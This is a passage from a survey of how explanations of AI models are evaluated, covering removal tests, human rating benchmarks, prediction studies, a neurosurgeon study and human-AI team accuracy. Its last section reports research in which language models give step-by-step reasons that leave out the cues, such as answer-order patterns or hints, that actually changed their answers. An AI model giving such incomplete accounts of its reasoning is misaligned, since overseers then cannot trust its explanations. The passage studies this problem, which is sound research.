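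These questions avoid a weakness of FPVG. Removing the object should change the correct answer from "yes" to "no", so a model that still answers "yes" is wrong, unless the picture contains another object of the same kind, such as a second glove. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) applies the same principle to parts of objects. It removes one essential part of a single photographed object, uses the unedited photograph as a control, and finds that models often report the missing part as visible.

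Teja and colleagues tested whether a model relies on the evidence in a scene by showing the scene's layers one after another and noting when the model first gave the correct answer. Depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, between just under 30% and 39% of the correct answers came before the layers with the evidence appeared. Those answers can't have relied on that evidence, though earlier layers may have contained useful hints.

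Researchers also use removal to prepare training data. *Zooming without Zooming v2* (2026) generates questions that should require several regions of a picture, then masks each region in turn. If the answer stays the same, the region may be irrelevant or the question may have a shortcut. Unlike FPVG, the method allows for chance by rejecting a question only when more than one region seems unnecessary. A single region can seem unnecessary by mistake, because part of it remains visible in a neighbouring crop or because the model's responses vary from run to run.

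*Evidence-RL* (2026) goes further and rewards a model during training when its correct answers depend on the evidence for them, rather than on the picture in general. It discounts the model's sensitivity to other regions and to the masking itself, so a model isn't rewarded for reacting to just any damage to the picture. FPVG has a similar safeguard in the run with only the relevant objects, because a well-grounded answer has to stay the same when everything else is removed.

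## Human ratings and user studies

Explanations are meant for people, but removal tests don't require anyone to look at them, and a map can pass every removal test without teaching its reader anything. Researchers who test explanations on people ask participants to rate an explanation, use it to predict what the model will do, or use it to decide a case themselves.

The same explanation can do well on one task and badly on another, because ratings measure plausibility, predictions measure what people have learned about the model's behaviour, and decisions measure whether the explanation improves people's work. Suppose the wolf classifier calls a husky in the snow a wolf. People rating its maps will probably prefer the one that highlights the animal to the one that highlights the snow. If they then have to predict what the classifier will call another husky in the snow, those who have studied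 snow maps will correctly say "wolf", while those who have studied animal maps will probably say "husky". If they have to name the animal themselves, only the snow map gives them a reason to overrule the classifier.

### A program that predicts ratings

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected about 633,000 ratings of explanations for image classifiers, produced by 20 methods for 1,000 pictures. Participants judged, among other things, whether an explanation matched how they would explain the predicted category themselves, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand. None of the questions was about what the classifier had relied on, which participants could not have known. Only 24 people provided the ratings, about 26,000 each on average, so this large dataset reflects the taste of few people.

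The researchers then trained a program, the PASTA-score, to predict the ratings. For a heatmap, a pretrained vision-language model converts the picture with the map laid over it into a list of numbers, and a small network turns these numbers and the category label into a rating. On pictures and explanation methods not used in training, the program's predictions for the first question had a rank correlation of about 0.50 with the most common human rating. A single annotator's correlation was 0.84, which may be inflated if that annotator's own vote counted towards the most common rating. For ease of understanding, the correlation was only 0.25 for the program and 0.72 for an annotator.

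The program does not take the classifier as an input. If two classifiers give the same label to a picture and an explanation method returns the same map for both, the maps get the same score, even if one classifier relied on the wolf and the other on the snow. The score can therefore match human taste well, but it can't measure whether a map is faithful to the model.

This matters when researchers use the score to choose or improve explanations. In one application, Kazmierczak and colleagues changed RISE, the explanation method that Petsiuk and colleagues had introduced along with their deletion and insertion tests. RISE hides random parts of a picture and rates each mask by the classifier's score for what remains visible. The new version rates masks by

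λ × predicted human rating + (1 − λ) × classifier's score.

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary RISE, and at λ = 1 the classifier's score does not affect the map. The researchers show results for two pictures and measure faithfulness by the correlation between predicted and actual drops in the classifier's output.

| λ | "Home or hotel": predicted rating | "Home or hotel": faithfulness | "Renaissance": predicted rating | "Renaissance": faithfulness |
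|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 | 2.82 | 0.069 |
| 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 | 2.96 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 | 3.15 | 0.067 |

At λ = 1, the maps began to show false regions of interest and omit real ones. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that such an explainer would fit human preferences but not reflect the model's behaviour. In the first picture, faithfulness fell by two thirds. In the second it hardly changed, even though a map that ignores the classifier's score should be clearly less faithful than one built from it. The measure therefore probably doesn't distinguish good maps from bad ones on that picture.

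In another application, the program picked the best-rated map for each picture from those of several methods. The chosen maps had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods. The researchers conclude that they can make explanations more interpretable without making them less faithful. However, both figures are close to zero, and the comparison is with the average method rather than the most faithful one. Picking the best-looking map for each picture also tends to favor maps that hide the model's odd behavior.

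The predicted ratings fell as classifiers got larger for methods that build maps from a network's internal values. The researchers suspect that large vision transformers store information in background patches, which are then highlighted on the map. If so, some low-rated maps may be accurate, and selecting for high ratings would remove them.

### Predicting what the model will do

Unlike ratings, people's predictions of a model's output can be wrong. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested how well 1,150 online workers could learn to predict an image classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, an attribution map for each. They then predicted its answers for seven new pictures.

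Participants saw no maps during the tests, because a map can give away the answer. If a method put a bright spot on the left for "wolf" and on the right for "husky", people could predict every answer from the maps without learning anything about how the classifier works. No participant saw more than one kind of map, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from another kind. One group never saw any maps. Another saw maps of whatever stands out in the picture, made without the classifier, to check whether having any map at all makes people pay more attention.

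The three tests used different pairs of categories: huskies and wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background; two plant families whose leaves can't be told apart by shape; and two species of fox that a standard ImageNet classifier often confuses. In the two animal tests, the classifier was wrong about half the pictures, so people who named the animal correctly would predict only half of its answers. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three tests for five of the six explanation methods, calculated from the published figures.

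| Maps that participants studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Made without the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Covering patches | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| GradCAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

GradCAM raised accuracy by 21 percentage points for huskies and wolves, where a coarse highlight on the snow is enough. For the leaves, gradient maps and SmoothGrad did best, with gains of about ten points. No method helped for the foxes. Maps made without the classifier didn't help in any of the three cases, so the other maps' gains came from what they showed and not from extra attention.

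Colin and colleagues also measured each method's faithfulness with the deletion test. Across the two tasks where maps helped, more faithful methods were no more useful, and perhaps slightly less so. The researchers find this alarming for a field that ranks its methods by such tests. Faithful maps may be hard for people to learn from, or the deletion test may be a poor measure of faithfulness, as its sensitivity to unnatural inputs suggests. Six methods on two tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right. Scores based on human annotations are no more reliable as a guide to usefulness. Colin and colleagues cite earlier work in which those scores did not track how much maps helped people make decisions.

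The researchers explain the fox result by arguing that a map shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what it found there. If a map marks the ears of both species, people still don't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two categories looked. Maps were less useful when the regions were more similar, and the fox regions were highly similar for every method. This is a correlation over three tasks that differ in many other ways, but the explanation is convincing. It implies that a perfectly faithful map could still fail a prediction study.

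People can also predict a classifier's answers well from an unfaithful explanation. Suppose a classifier separates huskies from wolves by their collars, while its maps mark the muzzle. People who learn to go by the muzzle will predict its answers very well until they see a husky without a collar. A prediction study is therefore a good test of an explanation only if its pictures separate the cue that the explanation marks from other cues that usually come with it. The husky and wolf task did this for the animal and the background, because half of the classifier's answers were wrong.

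Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider how much participants knew about machine learning, and novices and experts may find different maps most useful. Their design costs only about $50 for each method and task.

### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

People more often use a model to help them decide something than try to predict its output. In Jin, Fatehi and colleagues' *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, graded brain tumours from MRI scans. Each was assigned 25 scans, and 29 finished all 25. They first graded each scan on their own, then could revise their grade after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing a heatmap. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heatmap's highlighted area matched their clinical judgement.

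| Who graded the tumours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Surgeons alone | 82.5% |
| Surgeons who had seen the AI's answer | 87.7% |
| Surgeons who had seen the answer and the heatmap | 88.5% |
| The AI alone | 88.0% |

The AI's answer clearly helped the surgeons. The heatmap added 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, and some of that gain could come from having another look at the scan. The researchers had chosen the heatmap method, SmoothGrad, because it did best of 16 methods on their test of faithfulness. Surgeons improved mainly by moving towards the AI's answers. According to the researchers, the maps contained no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features that would have helped the surgeons recognise the AI's mistakes.

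The ratings of individual scans show the difficulty of judging an answer by how plausible its map looks. The maps for two correct answers received average plausibility ratings of 7.3 and 3.1. The maps for two wrong answers received 4.1 and 6.7, although the researchers doubt the official label of the scan rated 6.7. A surgeon who trusted the AI when its map looked right would have rejected the correct answer rated 3.1 and accepted the answer rated 6.7.

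*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* uses the same data to test whether plausible maps make people more likely to accept an answer. The average plausibility rating was 6.45 in the 649 decisions where the surgeon's final grade agreed with the AI's, and 3.82 in the 95 where it did not. Plausible maps were still associated with more agreement after the researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was.

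Jin, Li and Hamarneh, who ran the study, call this evidence indirect and acknowledge its main weakness. With only two possible grades, a surgeon may agree with the AI by reaching the same answer alone, without having accepted its advice. Agreement could also have affected the plausibility ratings, rather than the reverse. Surgeons rated how well a map matched their own judgement, and someone who already thinks the AI has the wrong grade is unlikely to find that its map matches. The small effect of the maps on accuracy fits this reading, though maps could also have pushed as many surgeons towards wrong answers as towards right ones. Since the study recorded a judgement before and after each map, a more informative analysis would include only surgeons who still disagreed with the AI when the map appeared, and compare how often they switched to its grade after seeing plausible and implausible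 maps.

### Convincing maps for wrong answers

Jin, Li and Hamarneh call an explanation misleading if it is plausible but the model's answer is wrong. To find out how common such explanations are, they tested 16 explanation methods on five similar networks that graded brain tumours with an average accuracy of 89%. Each method produced 370 maps, from 74 test scans per network. They measured a map's plausibility as the share of its highlighted area that fell inside the hand-drawn tumour outline. They counted a map as misleading if its plausibility was well above the probability that the network assigned to the correct grade.

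As we saw earlier, the methods with more plausible maps gave misleading explanations more often. The rank correlation was high, but this partly follows from the definition of a misleading explanation. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and a method's maps look convincing 40% of the time whether the answer is right or wrong. Then 4% of the method's explanations are misleading. If the maps looked convincing 70% of the time, 7% would be. We should expect the correlation unless some method's maps look less convincing when the model is wrong.

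The more important question is therefore whether such methods exist, and the evidence is mixed. In earlier work on brain and knee scans, the same group found no statistically clear difference in plausibility between maps for correct and incorrect answers. In another study, they found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the probability the model gave to the correct grade. There may be a weak signal, but a doctor could not rely on it for a single patient.

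Jin, Li and Hamarneh also acknowledge that their 16 methods differed in faithfulness as well as plausibility, so the result doesn't show what would happen if developers chose only among faithful methods. Five methods with similar, fairly high faithfulness showed the same tendency, but five are too few for a statistical test. The ranking of methods may also not carry over to other tasks. For twelve methods that they compared on both brain and knee scans, average plausibility on the two tasks was only moderately correlated.

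### When a person and a model do better together

Jin, Li and Hamarneh prove that plausible explanations can't make a person and a model more accurate together than either is alone if the explanations' plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right. Developers often hope explanations will bring this gain in accuracy. The proof assumes that the person either accepts the model's answer or ignores it and answers independently, and that the person is more likely to accept when the explanation is more plausible.

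Suppose the person is right 75% of the time and the AI 85% of the time. If plausibility doesn't depend on correctness, the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often, say 90% of the time. The team's accuracy is then

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.84.

The team's accuracy is a weighted average of 85% and 75%, so it can't be higher than the AI's 85%. More plausible explanations would raise the acceptance rate and bring the team closer to that limit, but at best the person would accept every AI answer, in which case they might as well leave the decision to the AI.

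Now suppose the explanations look better when the AI is right, so that the person accepts 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. There are three ways for the team to end up with the correct answer:

| What happens | Calculation | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right and the person accepts | 0.85 × 0.95 | 80.8% |
| The AI is right, and the person rejects its answer but is right too | 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.75 | 3.2% |
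| The AI is wrong, and the person rejects its answer and is right | 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.75 | 4.5% |

Together, the person and the AI get about 88% of the answers right, which is better than the AI alone. The person still accepts about 90% of the AI's answers, as before. The improvement comes entirely from *which* answers they reject, so a study that measures only how often people follow the AI would not detect the improvement.

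In general, the team beats the AI if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. In the example, the person corrects mistakes in 4.5% of all cases and introduces them in 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.25 ≈ 1.1%. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that people do as well on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others, while in practice people and the AI may struggle with the same cases. If the person is still right 75% of the time overall but only 40% of the time when the AI is wrong, the team's accuracy drops to about 87%.

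The theorem also does not account for what people know from other sources. A surgeon who recognises a typical tumour can overrule the AI without looking at the map, and Jin, Li and Hamarneh acknowledge that real users may weigh an AI's advice instead of just accepting or rejecting it. So a person and an AI might do better together than either would alone, even with uninformative explanations that contributed nothing to the improvement.

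### Helpful highlights that are false

Better decisions are not a reliable sign of good explanations, because explanations can improve decisions just by looking better for right answers. For example, the imaginary system from Jacovi and Goldberg described earlier highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Someone who is merely more inclined to believe the content words might accept 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, which gives the 88% accuracy calculated above. Someone who worked out the pattern could accept every answer with highlighted content words and ignore the AI otherwise. Their accuracy would be 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.75 ≈ 96%.

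But a developer who used these highlights to look for shortcuts, or an applicant who wanted to know why a bank had refused a loan, would learn nothing true about the model's reasons. The highlights in effect indicate how reliable each answer is, and a plain confidence score would do the same without misrepresenting those reasons. Real methods could work like this by accident, for example if their maps are tidier when the model is confident. Researchers running a decision study could test for this by adding a group that sees the AI's confidence instead of the map.

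Faithful maps can also make decisions worse. Suppose the wolf classifier correctly labels a wolf in the snow and the map highlights the snow. A sensible person may distrust the label and replace it with a worse guess. But the person has also learned that the classifier is unsound, which matters more than one wrong label if someone is about to install it in a place without snow. A study that counts only correct decisions on familiar pictures would measure the drop in accuracy but not this benefit.

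For this reason, Jin, Li and Hamarneh recommend testing an explanation against the purpose people have for it, such as finding biases or checking individual answers. They also suggest telling users how often a system gives misleading explanations, just as developers report how often its answers are wrong. Finally, they suggest showing the AI's second choice with its own explanation. If the maps for both tumour grades highlight the same region, the surgeon can see that the region doesn't favour either grade.

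### Explanations in words

A written note can add information that a heatmap leaves out. Jin, Li and Hamarneh give the example of a classifier that tells bees from flies and relies on the flower under the bee. A heatmap over that area is puzzling, but adding a note that the highlighted feature is the flower makes the classifier's mistake easy to understand. The classifier's reason is still implausible, because a flower doesn't make an insect a bee, so a score based on agreement with people would not reward the note.

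Text is also much easier to make convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people have written, produces a text to go with the model's answer. The component is trained to sound like those people, which doesn't guarantee that its text is true of the model. In current language models, the same network usually writes both the answer and the explanation, but the explanation may still leave out what produced the answer.

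Rating such texts doesn't solve the problem. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) offers a detailed rubric for the quality of written explanations, but states that the rubric is not meant to judge whether they are true. Raters may mark an explanation down if they find its evidence implausible, and the paper raises the concern that using plausibility as a criterion might encourage deception.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a fluent explanation can omit what influenced the answer. They gave language models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and rearranged the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even where it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step reasons for it that didn't mention the pattern. In one case, a model had to say whether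 a sentence about a footballer shooting from outside the "eighteen" was plausible. It correctly recognised the term as part of football when the examples had no pattern, but argued that it probably belonged to another sport when they did. Across 13 tasks, cues of this kind lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

Models that write long reasoning before they answer also often leave out what influenced their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's choice. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

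The researchers could tell that the explanations left out the cue only because they had changed it and seen the answer change with it. Nobody could have found the omission by reading the explanations more carefully. Each sentence might be sensible, so a person who rated the text or compared it with their own reasons would have no grounds to object.

A test of a written explanation must therefore be one that the explanation could fail. Recolouring the banana, the test suggested earlier for trained models, works here too. If a model explains its answer "yellow" by the look of the peel but still gives that answer when the peel is green, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete, however sensible it sounds. If the answer changes to "green", the explanation passes the test, but other cues may also have played a part, and the tester would have to change those too to find out.
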